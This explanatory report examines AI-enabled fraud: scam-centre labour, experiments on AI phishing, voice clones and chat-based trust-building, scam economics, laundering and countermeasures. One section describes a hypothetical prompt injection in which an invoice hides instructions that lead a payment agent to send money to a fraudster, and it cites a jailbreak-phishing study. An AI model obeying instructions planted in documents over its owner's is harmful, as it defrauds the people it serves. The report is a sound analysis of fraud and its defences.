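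There is very little information about losses. Date Bait may have been making thousands of dollars a day, but that figure comes from the scammers' own messages, and OpenAI says it couldn't verify it. The one sum OpenAI printed from a letter to a victim seems to be wrong. It converts 20.5 million rupiah to $12,000, but at the exchange rate of the time that was about $1,200. The FBI and one of the law firms impersonated by the fake lawyers had issued public warnings, which provide some outside confirmation of that scam.

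The figures that companies publish about their own defences are no substitute. Microsoft says it stopped $4 billion in fraud attempts in the year to April 2025, but that figure doesn't show how much of the fraud involved AI. OpenAI says people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. That comparison is reassuring only if both uses matter equally, and a scammer may send one translated text to a thousand people, while someone who checks a suspicious text protects only one. OpenAI can also count only the scammers it recognises.

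Evidence from outside the AI companies would help. The security firm SOCRadar learned about the November card thefts because the attacker left a server containing the agents' logs open to the internet. If police seized a similar server from a scam centre, they could see which messages the software sent by itself, when people stepped in and how much each victim paid.

### Agents that spend their owners' money

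Fraudsters may also target AI agents. Technology companies are promoting assistants that can search for a product, choose a seller and pay. A fraudster who can mislead such an assistant may not need to deceive its owner.

In the best-documented example so far, ChatGPT recommended fraudulent copies of a retailer's closed website to shoppers. The British shoe retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026. A larger chain, Next, bought the brand, and the old website closed. Fraudsters then set up copies of it to catch people who were still looking for the shop. Ask Silver, a service that checks suspected scams, found in June that ChatGPT had recommended some of them, according to RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from a British security think tank.

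A shopper who followed such a link still had to decide whether to buy, and might have noticed something wrong with the site. An agent with permission to pay would remove that chance to notice. Few people seem to shop through agents yet. The department store John Lewis says AI agents account for 2.5 per cent of searches, up from 0.3 per cent a year earlier.

RUSI's only example of an agent paying a fraudster is hypothetical. A very small business lets an agent settle routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice containing hidden instructions to use different bank details, and the agent follows them. This attack, called prompt injection, is possible because a language model receives both its owner's instructions and a document's contents as text, and may follow the wrong instructions.

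The trick is much like the false supplier's email that fooled the commodity firm in Singapore. An agent might be easier to protect than an employee in one respect, because its owner could allow it to pay only accounts that a person has already checked. The payment software would have to enforce this limit, because the same trick could get the agent to break a rule given only in its instructions.

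It isn't clear who would bear the loss. British rules give victims two ways to get their money back, but RUSI explains why neither is certain to work here. Banks must refund payments that the customer didn't authorise, but a customer can consent in advance, and this business had told its agent to pay invoices. The owner could argue that permission to pay a supplier's invoice doesn't cover paying a criminal who tampered with one.

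The other route, introduced in October 2024, covers payments that people authorise because a fraudster has tricked them. Very small businesses qualify for it. But the rules define such a scam as one in which someone sets out to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer", and in RUSI's example the fraudster has manipulated only the software. The bank could therefore contest a claim under the first route by arguing that the payment was authorised, and a claim under the second by arguing that nobody deceived the owner.

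## Experiments on how well AI deceives people

Chainalysis could only observe which gangs had bought AI tools. In an experiment, researchers can randomly assign people to receive messages from an AI or from a person, so the two groups differ only by chance in how trusting or busy they are. The same team sends both kinds of message, so neither kind has a bigger criminal organisation behind it. Random assignment removes the selection effect that makes the 4.5 figure hard to interpret.

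Experiments have a different weakness in that they don't measure how much fraud the deception would lead to. Researchers can't steal from their participants, so they stop before any money changes hands. Instead they count clicks on a link, made-up secrets that people reveal over the phone, or installations of a harmless app.

### Phishing emails

Spear phishing is phishing with a message tailored to one recipient. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI could do it as well as human experts. They recruited 101 people, mostly around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly assigned each person to one of four groups.

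The first group received ordinary spam, edited slightly to get past filters, and 12 per cent clicked the link. The click rate was 54 per cent for an email written by human experts, 54 per cent for a fully automated AI system, and 56 per cent for the same system when a person corrected its work. The link led to a survey, and the researchers explained the deception afterwards. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), gives the same click rates.

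The ratio of 54 to 12 matches Chainalysis's figure of 4.5 only by coincidence. It doesn't support that figure, because the experts, who used no AI, also did 4.5 times as well as the spam.

The AI system looked up each person online and wrote about that person's work. The experts wrote one email offering research posts to students in any field and sent it to their whole group. The experiment therefore compared two complete methods, not two writers with the same information. The groups were also small, with about 25 people in each, so the true gap between AI and the experts could be more than 25 percentage points in either direction.

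A later study, *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025), sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California. Twelve people clicked the link, or 11 per cent of the volunteers. That is about one click for every 22 emails. The researchers call these people "compromised", although the link only took them to a page about the study. No one received human-written emails, so the study can't show whether those would have worked better or worse. The volunteers also knew they were in a study about email, which may have made them more careful.

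Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a much larger experiment on 7,741 employees of a German university. The emails were part of a compulsory training programme that the staff council had approved. The university told employees beforehand that a phishing exercise was coming, and anyone who clicked saw a page of advice.

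Emails personalised by AI had a click rate of 10.0 per cent, compared with 3.7 per cent for generic emails written by AI and 4.1 per cent for generic emails written by a person. Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation with AI "almost triples" the click rate.

That comparison isn't fully random, however. The AI couldn't personalise an email to someone it found nothing about, so employees without public information received only generic emails, and they made up most of the generic groups. Fortunately, the researchers also sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen employees who did have public information, which allows a fairer comparison:

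| Public information about the employee | Personalised by AI | Generic, written by AI | Generic, written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| A medium amount | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| A lot | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| None | Not sent | 3.2% | 4.0% |

Among employees with public information, the click rate averaged about 10.4 per cent for personalised emails and about 5.9 per cent for generic ones. AI personalisation therefore multiplied the click rate by about 1.8, not by almost three. Only about 35 of the 600 employees who were sent generic emails clicked, so the true factor could plausibly be from 1.3 to 2.5.

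Even some of that gain may come from the emails' topics rather than their personal details. The generic email written by a person asked employees to reset a password and the one written by AI asked them to fill in a survey, while the personalised emails offered things like conference invitations and research collaborations. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a review of phishing research, describes an experiment on 7,225 students in which the average click rate across all the emails was 13.3 per cent. A threat about course registration got 37.3 per cent, which suggests that a good choice of topic can matter as much as anything AI adds.

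Czybik and colleagues also had a senior researcher write personalised emails by hand, spending seven minutes on each. 24 of the 99 people who received one clicked, more than twice the AI's rate. Differences between the experiments may explain why Heiding and colleagues found a tie instead. Czybik and colleagues deliberately used smaller models that a criminal could run in private, and their only human writer was a phishing specialist. A stronger model would probably have narrowed the gap.

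The AI was far cheaper, though, at about 3 cents and 45 seconds of computing per email. That comes to roughly 30 cents per click, compared with nearly half an hour of the researcher's work.

Personal details make phishing emails more persuasive only when they are right. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 American workers phishing emails that an AI model had written about their jobs. The least personal emails mentioned only the workplace, while the most personal also named a colleague and a shared project. The odds that a worker would choose to open the link rose by 28 per cent at each of the three steps from least to most personal, roughly doubling overall. However, wrong or vague details made people suspicious.

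The workers knew every email was fake and only said what they would do. The result is therefore better evidence of which details convince people than of how many people would click.

### A week of conversation

Romance baiting takes weeks, so click rates are of little use for studying it. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) combined an experiment with interviews of 145 people who had worked in these scams. Most were trafficking survivors whom the researchers found through charities and personal contacts.

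In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 per cent of the staff found targets and built their trust. The rest were managers and other senior staff. Workers handed each victim to a senior scammer for the final stage, talking the victim into investing.

The researchers asked 34 of the insiders about AI, in interviews from late 2024 onwards, and all of them said ChatGPT was part of daily work. Workers used it to translate, polish their messages and draft replies. Nobody described a scam in which AI did everything, or even all of the trust-building. The main obstacle was that trafficked workers still cost less than an AI model.

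This makes it harder to read the 4.5 figure as the effect of AI. If replacing workers with AI multiplied a gang's revenue by 4.5, the cost of the software would be unlikely to deter the gang. But the managers may not have known how much AI could earn them, and Gressel and colleagues expect more automation as prices fall.

The researchers simulated the trust-building stage. Twenty-two participants each chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days. They believed both were human, but one was an AI agent. Because every participant talked to both partners, differences between participants can't explain the result. The conversations were friendly, not romantic. An ethics board had approved the deception, and staff watched for signs of distress and told participants the truth at the end.

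On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46 per cent and the human partners 18 per cent. Participants also gave the AI higher scores on standard questionnaires about trust. If there were no real difference, a gap that large would occur by chance about 7 times in 1,000.

The result for the app is less certain because the percentages represent only ten people who obeyed the AI and four who obeyed the human. If those four also obeyed the AI, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3 per cent of the time. If none of them did, the figure would be 18 per cent. Some participants may also have had more use for the productivity app the AI recommended than for the puzzle game the humans recommended.

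The human partners were a fairly weak comparison. They came from the first author's university and had six hours of training, whereas a scam worker may have months of practice and a manager who punishes failure. Participants sent 70 to 80 per cent of their messages to the AI, which was attentive all day and restarted the conversation when it lapsed. One participant called its company "almost addictive". This attentiveness is an advantage for AI, but a scam centre can get some of the same benefit by working staff in shifts.

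Participants had also agreed to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas many real targets stop replying on the first evening. Ten of the 32 people who started the study dropped out, so the results cover only those willing to continue for a week.

When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly picked which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, which is plausible, since scam victims often recognise the warning signs only afterwards. Participants may also have noticed something odd at the time and liked the AI anyway. The experiment is good evidence that an AI can win a stranger's trust over a week of text messages, but much weaker evidence that AI does this two and a half times as well as a professional scammer.

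### Automated telephone calls

Software has less time to respond in a phone call than in a text exchange. Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, built a system that could hold a phone call by itself ("vishing" is phishing by voice). It transcribed the other person's speech, used a language model to write a reply and read the reply aloud in a synthetic voice.

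For ethical reasons, the 240 participants played secretaries at an invented company, with made-up secrets to protect. Each received three calls. Two callers had harmless requests, and the third tried to get a password, a social security number or the chief executive's direct phone number. The participants didn't know that the callers were software.

The system got a secret from 124 of the 240 participants, or 52 per cent. Of the 60 told only to behave professionally, 77 per cent gave one away. Of the 60 given the strongest warning, which mentioned earlier telephone attacks on the company, 33 per cent did. A call cost about 39 cents, so each success cost between 50 cents and $1.16, depending on how strongly the participants were warned.

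These rates probably overstate how well the system would do against real companies. A person playing a helpful secretary has little reason to guard a fictional password and will not lose a job for revealing it. The study also had no human callers, so although it shows that software can make such calls cheaply, it doesn't show whether software is better at them than a person.

The synthetic voice may not give such a caller away. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played 22 listeners the openings of 16 scam calls, half in AI voices and half recorded by people reading the same scripts. The listeners labelled only 37.5 per cent correctly, when guessing would have produced about 50. They tended to mistake the AI voices for human and the human voices for AI. Many relied on pauses and filler words, which the researchers had written into both versions. The clips used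 only two AI voices and two human speakers, so other voices might have produced quite a different score.

### Cloned voices

Both studies used stock voices that didn't imitate anybody. A criminal posing as a chief executive or a grandchild needs to sound like a particular person.

To test how well AI deceives people, two studies played listeners pairs of recordings and asked whether the same person was speaking. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) used mostly single sentences from members of the public. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) used clips from interviews and podcasts with 100 public figures.

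| Pair of recordings | Judged the same person, 304 listeners (2025, median) | Judged the same person, 1,290 listeners (2026, average) |
|---|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one person | 100% | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of that person | 83% | 59% |
| Real recordings of two different people | 11% | 26% |

In both studies, listeners accepted a clone somewhat less often than a genuine recording and much more often than a stranger's voice. The 2026 rates for genuine pairs are lower, probably because the two clips came from different interviews, with different microphones and moods. When Tang and Groh used two parts of the same recording, listeners answered "same" 91 per cent of the time. The researchers had matched the speakers by accent, sex and age, which probably explains the high rate for strangers.

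Tang and Groh also provide some of the evidence missing from Group-IB's claim about ten seconds of audio. They made each clone from a single recording, and the recordings in their dataset averaged 11.6 seconds. Roughly that much audio is evidently enough to make a clone that strangers often accept. Their study doesn't show that the clone would get past a bank's voice check, a claim that Interpol added.

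Most of the listeners didn't know the voices. In the 2026 study, 78 per cent of judgements came from people who hadn't correctly named the speaker. A fraudster usually has to fool somebody who knows the voice well, such as an employee or a parent. Knowing the voice could make that person harder or easier to fool. A mother may notice that her son never talks like that, but she is also used to hearing him tired, ill or on a bad line, and may accept a recording that a stranger would reject. Neither study put its listeners in a frightening situation, where the emergency might distract them from the voice.

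Barrington and colleagues asked a separate group of 300 listeners to label single clips as real or AI-generated. The listeners correctly identified 60.8 per cent of the clones (the hit rate) but also labelled 32.6 per cent of the real voices as AI-generated (the false-alarm rate). Both rates are needed to judge how well people can tell the voices apart, because a listener who labelled every clip AI-generated would identify every clone.

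These rates help explain why 21 per cent of people in an LSEG survey believed they had heard a cloned voice imitating someone they knew. If 1 in 100 urgent calls that seemed to come from a relative used a cloned voice, 10,000 such calls would include 100 cloned ones and 9,900 genuine ones. Listeners with these rates would suspect about 61 of the cloned calls and about 3,200 of the genuine ones, so nearly all of their suspicions would be wrong.

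Better recordings may make voice clones even harder to detect. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) made clones from about four minutes of speech per person and found that they could sound as real as human recordings, but not more real. Listeners also rated the AI voices as more dominant than the human ones, which could help a fraudster impersonate a chief executive. However, the researchers removed breaths and hesitations from all the recordings, which may have taken away some of the clues that listeners would normally use.

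Voice clones copy some speakers better than others. In *Acoustic and perceptual differences between standard and accented speech* (2026), listeners rated clones of accented speakers as less similar to the originals, but easier to understand. If the software handles a boss's accent badly, an employee in Singapore or Hong Kong might therefore notice that the accent is weaker than usual.

It may be hard to teach people to tell fake voices from real ones. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to fake voices but didn't make listeners better at identifying them.

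### From a click to a payment

A person who clicks a phishing link hasn't lost anything yet. They still have to type in a password or card number, and the criminals have to use it before the bank steps in. An 85-year-old retired doctor who clicked in the study of older volunteers told Heiding and Lermen that he had recently almost lost money to a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction. The email also has to get past the spam filter, which the university in the German experiment had told to let the messages through.

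Heiding and colleagues estimated in 2024 that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. They had measured the click rates but had to borrow most of the other numbers. For the share of clicks that bring in money, they used the median for legitimate businesses in marketing data, 2.35 per cent, and they assumed that each success brings in $136. With a click rate of 54 per cent, an AI email is then worth 54 per cent of 2.35 per cent of $136, or about $1.72. The experts' email is worth almost exactly the same, because its click rate was the same.

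The AI's entire advantage in this estimate therefore comes from saving time. Heiding and colleagues allowed one minute of work for an AI email and 30 minutes for an expert one. After subtracting an average American wage, they found that the AI user gains about $66 an hour and the expert loses about $31.

But the experts in the experiment sent one email to their whole group. Spreading the half hour over all 24 recipients puts the expert's gain at about $48 an hour and removes most of the difference. The researchers rightly point out that a single email wouldn't suit a large and varied audience, so the time an expert really needs per recipient probably lies between the two estimates.

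A multiple as large as 50 also requires generous assumptions. Of the six scenarios in the researchers' table, both methods make money in only one, which assumes the highest success rate after a click and a Russian wage. In that scenario, the AI earns $339 an hour and the expert $6. Because the expert's profit is so close to zero, a slight change in the assumptions can double the ratio or make it meaningless. The researchers also left out the work of turning a click into money, and they acknowledge that their profit estimates are probably too high as a result.

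A higher click rate raises revenue proportionally only if the additional people who click are as likely to pay as the others and pay as much, which may not be the case. Suppose that 1,000 people receive a crude email, 60 click and 6 of those pay. A better email gets 100 clicks. If the 40 additional people pay at the same rate, there are 10 payments. But they would have ignored the crude email, so they may be warier, and many will leave when the page asks for a card number. If only one of the 40 pays, there are 7 payments, so a two-thirds increase in clicks raises revenue by only a sixth.

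A gang's revenue also depends on the rest of its operation. If AI wins the trust of twice as many romance-baiting victims but the gang has no additional senior scammers to take them over, some victims will lose interest while they wait. The gang could choose the richest victims, so its revenue would probably still rise, but not necessarily double.

AI could also help at several steps of a fraud, and the gains would then multiply. An improvement of 65 per cent at each of three steps, such as getting a reply, winning trust and obtaining a payment, would multiply revenue by 4.5. No experiment has followed the same people through all three steps, so this is only a possibility, but a modest effect on clicks doesn't rule out a large effect on revenue.

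Comparing AI with human experts is a particularly poor guide to Chainalysis's figure, because most scammers aren't experts. An AI that only equals a specialist could greatly help a gang that sends clumsy spam, but it wouldn't get more clicks for a gang that already has excellent writers. The 4.5 figure compares different gangs with one another, so it measures neither effect.

Experiments also usually hold constant the number of people a gang can reach, which is what AI changes most. The phishing researcher in Germany spent 11 hours and 40 minutes on 100 emails and got 24 clicks. In that time, one graphics processor could have produced about 930 emails. The AI's click rate was less than half the researcher's, but that many emails would still have brought in about 93 clicks, almost four times as many.

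## The economics of cheaper deception

A cheap click is worth having only if the money it eventually brings in covers the cost of the whole operation. One formula holds the main pieces:

profit = N × (r × v × (1 − m) − c) − F

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of people the gang approaches | 100,000 |
| r | Share of those people who pay | 0.1% |
| v | Average payment | $2,764 |
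| m | Share of each payment that money launderers keep | 20% |
| c | Cost of approaching one person, including any time spent talking to them | $1.50 |
| F | Fixed costs such as rent, which don't depend on N | $20,000 |

The $2,764 is Chainalysis's figure for the average payment to a crypto scam in 2025. The other values are invented, and the example assumes that each victim pays once.

One hundred victims pay a total of $276,400. The launderers keep about $55,300, the approaches cost $150,000 and the fixed costs are $20,000, so the gang makes about $51,100. If AI cuts the cost of each approach to 30 cents, the approaches cost $30,000 in total and profit rises to about $171,100, or 3.3 times as much, even though the same victims pay the same amounts. Chainalysis compared revenue, so its method would show no difference between the two cases.

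| Situation | Victims | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | $276,400 | $51,100 |
| AI cuts the cost of an approach to 30 cents | 100 | $276,400 | $171,100 |
| AI, but a warier public | 50 | $138,200 | $60,600 |
| No AI and a warier public | 50 | $138,200 | −$59,400 |

The gain may not last, because people who receive many convincing messages may become warier. If only half as many pay as a result, profit falls to about $60,600, which is 18 per cent more than the gang made before it had AI, and a gang that still spends $1.50 on each approach loses money. AI-enabled fraud would then be far more profitable than other fraud, even though the criminals using AI made only slightly more than before. Comparing AI users with other criminals at a single moment can't show how little the AI users' profits have grown.

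### The cost of people who never pay

In the example, nearly all of the $150,000 is spent on the 99,900 people who pay nothing. Cormac Herley, a Microsoft researcher, argued in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (2012) that this kind of waste limits fraud. He wrote that scammers have the same problem as medical tests and spam filters. Along with true positives, who pay, they pursue false positives, who answer their messages and take up their time but give them nothing.

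Herley used this to explain why scammers tell absurd stories about West African riches. Most people laugh at them and don't reply. This keeps the scammer from spending hours on people who would probably see through the fraud later, and the few who do reply are his best prospects.

His argument depends on conversation being expensive. In another invented example, a scammer emails a million people either a plausible story or a far-fetched one. Each victim again brings in $2,764, less the launderers' 20 per cent, and sending the emails costs nothing.

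| | Plausible story | Far-fetched story |
|---|---|---|
| People who reply | 10,000 | 500 |
| People who eventually pay | 100 | 50 |
| Profit if a conversation costs $30 | −$78,900 | $95,600 |
| Profit if a conversation costs 30 cents | $218,100 | $110,400 |

When each conversation costs the scammer $30, only the far-fetched story makes money. At 30 cents, the plausible story earns about twice as much as the far-fetched one, and the scammer no longer has a reason to put doubtful people off. The 50 additional victims are people who would have deleted the far-fetched email. If AI does make conversation this cheap, a far-fetched story will be a less useful warning sign, because fewer scammers will need to use one.

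Cheaper conversation also makes more groups of people worth targeting. With the values in the first example, a group is worth approaching if more than about one person in 1,500 pays. At 30 cents an approach, one in 7,400 is enough. Herley calculated that when potential victims become ten times rarer in a population, the number a scammer finds can fall a thousandfold. Their rarity accounts for a factor of ten. The other factor of a hundred arises because the scammer must be much choosier, so he passes over most of the people who would have paid. He doesn't need to be so choosy if approaches cost so little that he can talk to almost anyone.

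Thousands of nearly free conversations would also give a scammer one way to learn whom to target. This is otherwise hard because, as Herley described, a scammer needs many victims to find out what a promising target looks like, but can't find many victims until he knows.

Scam centres still filter people much as Herley would expect. Workers told Gressel and colleagues that they had to find out a target's age, job, family background and investment experience in the first few conversations, after which the team decided whether to continue. They dropped people who had little money, replied rarely or kept expressing doubts. A gang with cheap enough software could keep talking to all of them, in case a few eventually paid.

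The security company F-Secure tested how cheaply AI models can carry on scam conversations. In its study, *I Do Intend to Deliver*, ten models played a seller who gives away patio furniture but wants a $70 delivery fee, or half of it, in advance. The buyers were also AI models, instructed to want the furniture, so the 61 per cent rate of conversations ending in payment is weak evidence of how people would behave. Running both sides of all 1,200 conversations cost $18.12, or about 1.5 cents each. At that price, a scammer who collected $35 a time would cover the cost of the models even if only one conversation in 2,300 led to a payment.

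Real buyers would take longer. The typical successful conversation in the study ended by the buyer's third turn or so, whereas people ask for more photos, disappear for two days and return with another question. F-Secure also left out the costs of the marketplace listing, an account that the site doesn't delete, and a way to move the money. These make each approach cost much more than generating the messages.

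### Whether AI replaces the workers

Until recently, talking to targets at this scale required holding many people in scam centres. Interpol estimates that hundreds of thousands of people work there, many of them by force. By late 2025 it had recorded trafficking victims of nearly 80 nationalities, up from 66 in the first quarter of that year. The increase reflects wider recruitment or reporting by more countries, but it doesn't measure how many people work in the centres.

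There doesn't seem to be a reliable yearly headcount that would show whether software is replacing workers. *Anti-Money Laundering Watchdog FATF Targets Scam Compounds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, put the number of people forced to scam in Myanmar alone at 120,000. The UN's human rights office published the same number for Myanmar in 2023, so FATF may have reused it.

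The best evidence comes from workers' descriptions of their jobs. Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man held in a centre in Myanmar, told the Associated Press and the television programme *Frontline* that he chatted with more than 100 people at a time while supervisors walked around with electric batons. He had four days to make each of them fall in love with a Singaporean woman called Ella. He used software that ran on American AI models. Records he smuggled out show that he targeted some 50,000 people in a month, according to *How global scammers use U.S. tech to fleece people* (2026).

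"Everyone is a robot there," he said, though the gang still needed him at the desk. If holding him cost the gang a hypothetical $2,000 a month, it spent about 4 cents on each person he targeted, far less than the $1.50 in the first example. This makes it easier to believe the insiders who told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked workers were still cheaper than an AI model. However, those interviews ended in 2025, and AI prices have been falling.

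*Deceptive by Design* (2026) also describes AI as an aid to workers. The study is by C4ADS, an American non-profit that worked with the Associated Press on the same investigation. C4ADS interviewed scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines and examined two sets of tools they had used. Workers in the compounds relied on machine translation, mass messaging and deepfakes. The tools also included screen monitoring, which presumably helps managers more than workers.

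AI has gone furthest in replacing workers at the opening-message stage. The researcher Ling Li told Fortune (2025) that AI already writes and sends these messages in some centres, and she expects that language models may eventually take over later steps. Li is one of Gressel's co-authors, so her account and their paper are not independent. In the paper's interviews from late 2024 on, fewer than 35 per cent of insiders described trials in which one worker used AI to answer several targets at once. Koorimannil's account suggests that at least one centre has gone well beyond a trial.

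AI has also created jobs in fraud. Recruiters for scam compounds in Cambodia, Myanmar and Laos advertise for people, called "AI models", to appear on deepfake video calls. The advertisements mention around 100 calls a day, according to Malwarebytes' *Scam compounds hiring “AI models” to seal the deal* (2026), which relays reporting by WIRED. In a 12-hour shift, that would leave about seven minutes per call.

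Other signs suggest that gangs still want human workers. The UN's migration agency warned in July 2026 that its caseload of trafficking victims from scam centres was growing, and that many were educated English speakers, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Criminal gangs luring hundreds of thousands of people* (2026). English speakers ought to be among the first workers that good translation software replaces. Chainalysis found that cryptocurrency payments to suspected trafficking services rose 85 per cent in 2025, according to the law firm Dudkowiak. Those services include agents who supply labour to scam centres, but also prostitution networks and sellers of child abuse material, so the rise is weak evidence of the centres' demand for workers.

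A gang might keep its workers even after software becomes cheaper. It has often already paid a trafficker for them, and switching to AI doesn't recover that money. It can also charge them for food and lodging (one insider told Gressel and colleagues about a bill for "breathing seaside air") or demand a ransom from their families. And if software lets one worker handle five times as many targets, each worker brings in more money, which gives the gang a reason to hold more people as long as there are enough new targets.

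Police raids, by contrast, give gangs a reason to replace workers with AI, because software doesn't need housing that police can search. FATF reported in November 2026 that gangs were moving from large compounds to apartments, hotels and rented office floors, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Scam Networks Shift To Smaller Operations* (2026). FATF attributed the move to pressure from the authorities, and warned that fewer visible compounds did not mean fewer criminal networks or less money. Gangs would use smaller sites if AI were replacing workers, but also if they had spread the same number of workers over more buildings.

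So far, the evidence suggests much more strongly that AI assists human scammers than that it replaces them, though opening messages are a partial exception. Interpol's Stephanie Baroud expects automation to reshape human trafficking rather than end it, according to a news summary by AllMind.

### More messages, same victims

Interpol wrote that AI boosts the "efficiency and effectiveness" of fraud, which accelerates its industrialisation. In the formula, greater efficiency lowers the cost per approach, and greater effectiveness raises the share of people who pay or the average payment.

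Fraud was industrialised before AI. The centres that Gressel and colleagues studied had HR departments, quotas, training courses and scripts that workers copied and pasted. A Chinese trafficking victim from a compound in Cambodia said a copy of a fake investment site cost little more than $200. AI can increase the volume of fraud, since a business that halves its costs usually tries to produce more.

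Suppose the gang in the first example keeps spending $150,000 on approaches after the cost falls to 30 cents each. It can now reach 500,000 people. If the same share of them pay, it gets 500 victims and makes about $935,600, which is 18 times its original profit and five times its original revenue.

But other gangs can buy the same software. If they all send five times as many messages and the total number of victims doesn't change, each gang is back to the 100 victims and $51,100 profit it had before AI. The public gets five times as many fraudulent messages, and only the sellers of AI tools gain.

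The truth is presumably somewhere between these two results, but nobody seems to have measured where. Some romance scammers on the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied complained that targets had become suspicious of anything automated. Herley's calculation suggests that this could hurt scammers badly, because the number of victims they find falls much faster than the number who exist. But AI translation also lets gangs target people in countries that few gangs used to target. Koorimannil's list included a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan and a tailor in Kurdistan.

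Gangs don't only compete, either. For those that run recovery scams, like the fake lawyers OpenAI described, another gang's victim is a good lead.

Competition probably favours large gangs. A gang that spends $100,000 on engineers to save $1.20 per approach recovers the money only if it approaches more than about 83,000 people. Gressel and colleagues found that the syndicates employ software teams and AI specialists, which a beginner can't do. Beginners can rent tools instead, which removes much of this advantage, but large gangs still benefit from already having somewhere to send the money.

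### Getting the money out

Software can't create a safe place to put stolen money. If AI brings in more payments than launderers can handle, launderers can charge more and take some of the gain. In the first example, they would have to raise their share from 20 to about 63 per cent to take all of it.

Laundering seems to be expanding too. Chainalysis estimated that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, and that Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion of it. Those networks had grown from a handful of active wallets a few years earlier to nearly 1,800, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). Some of that growth may be due to Chainalysis getting better at finding the wallets. The $16.1 billion also includes the proceeds of other crimes, so it can't be compared directly with the $14 billion that Chainalysis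 counted as going to scams.

Fraudsters share these laundering services with other criminals. FATF reported that a Cambodian financial conglomerate laundered at least $4 billion between 2021 and 2025, using the same infrastructure for the proceeds of fraud and North Korean cyber theft. A network that already serves several kinds of crime can probably take on more fraud fairly quickly. Laundering fees would be the best clue to whether laundering capacity is limiting fraud, because a shortage should push them up. Burns Koven told the Senate committee that many merchants on the Telegram marketplaces barely disguise what they sell, so researchers could probably track launderers' quoted fees over time.

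Payments through ordinary banks need money mules, people who let criminals move money through their accounts, sometimes unknowingly. If each account handles ten payments before the bank spots and closes it, a gang with 100 victims needs 10 accounts and one with 500 needs 50. Each mule is also another person who may talk, panic or keep the money. AI may loosen this limit too, by helping criminals open accounts in invented names. Participants at an October 2026 summit concluded that AI was defeating banks' identity checks on new customers, according to GCFFC's *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026), but the summary gives no figures for how often this succeeds.

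Banks can also stop the victim's payment. They can check whether the name the customer typed matches the name on the receiving account. Plenitude Consulting's *FATF Publishes Paper on Tackling Cyber-Enabled Fraud* (2026) lists this check among FATF's measures. It works poorly if the scammer has given the victim the mule's real name and a reason for paying that person. Jonathan Frost of BioCatch, which sells fraud detection to banks, told Muncaster that victims may also trust the scammer more than the bank. Burns Koven pointed out that banks hesitate to limit what customers do with their own money.

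FATF considers the first 24 to 72 hours critical for freezing stolen funds, so although a gang can spend weeks deceiving a victim, it has to move the money quickly once the victim sends it. FATF also found that criminals increasingly ask for cryptocurrency directly, or convert the money into it at once, to make recovery harder.

Cheaper deception makes all these checks less of a deterrent. The gang in the first example would lose money without AI if banks stopped 24 of its 100 payments, but with AI, banks would have to stop 78. Real payments vary widely in size, so banks could cause the same loss by stopping fewer of them, provided they caught the largest.

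## Before-and-after evidence on countermeasures

In its assessment, Interpol also recommends measures to stop payments and freeze assets quickly, simpler ways to report fraud, and routine data sharing among police, banks, telephone operators and technology companies. It also asks for laws against the malicious use of generative AI for impersonation and voice cloning.

Apart from those laws and some training in recognising AI-generated content, little of this depends on whether a criminal used AI. A bank can freeze an account just as well when the fraudster wrote every message by hand. The laws may add less than they seem to, because taking money by imitating somebody is already a crime in most countries. They would probably matter most against people who supply cloned voices to fraudsters without deceiving anyone themselves.

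Singapore, Australia and the United Kingdom took major steps against fraud between 2023 and 2025, while AI tools were spreading. Their loss figures give a rough idea of whether defences can keep up.

### Shadow Storm and the awareness campaign

On the day it published the assessment, Interpol launched Operation Shadow Storm, a task force against scam centres, with funding from the British Home Office. Investigators are meant to pool information on scammers' bank accounts, crypto wallets, phone numbers and social media profiles, then freeze the accounts, shut down the channels and raid the centres, according to the UK government's *Global taskforce launched to hunt down overseas scammers* (2026). The work begins in Southeast Asia. By early December 2026, neither Interpol nor the British government appeared to have published any results.

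Interpol's *Over 5,800 arrests, USD 293 million intercepted in global fraud bust* gives the main results of a separate operation, First Light 2026. The arrest total and the amount intercepted measure what the police did in three months. They don't show how much fraud the arrests prevented, since a gang can quickly replace a junior scammer.

Interpol also issued guidelines for setting up national anti-scam centres, which it says summarise successful approaches from police forces around the world. Singapore and Australia already had such centres, so their records are a partial test of the advice.

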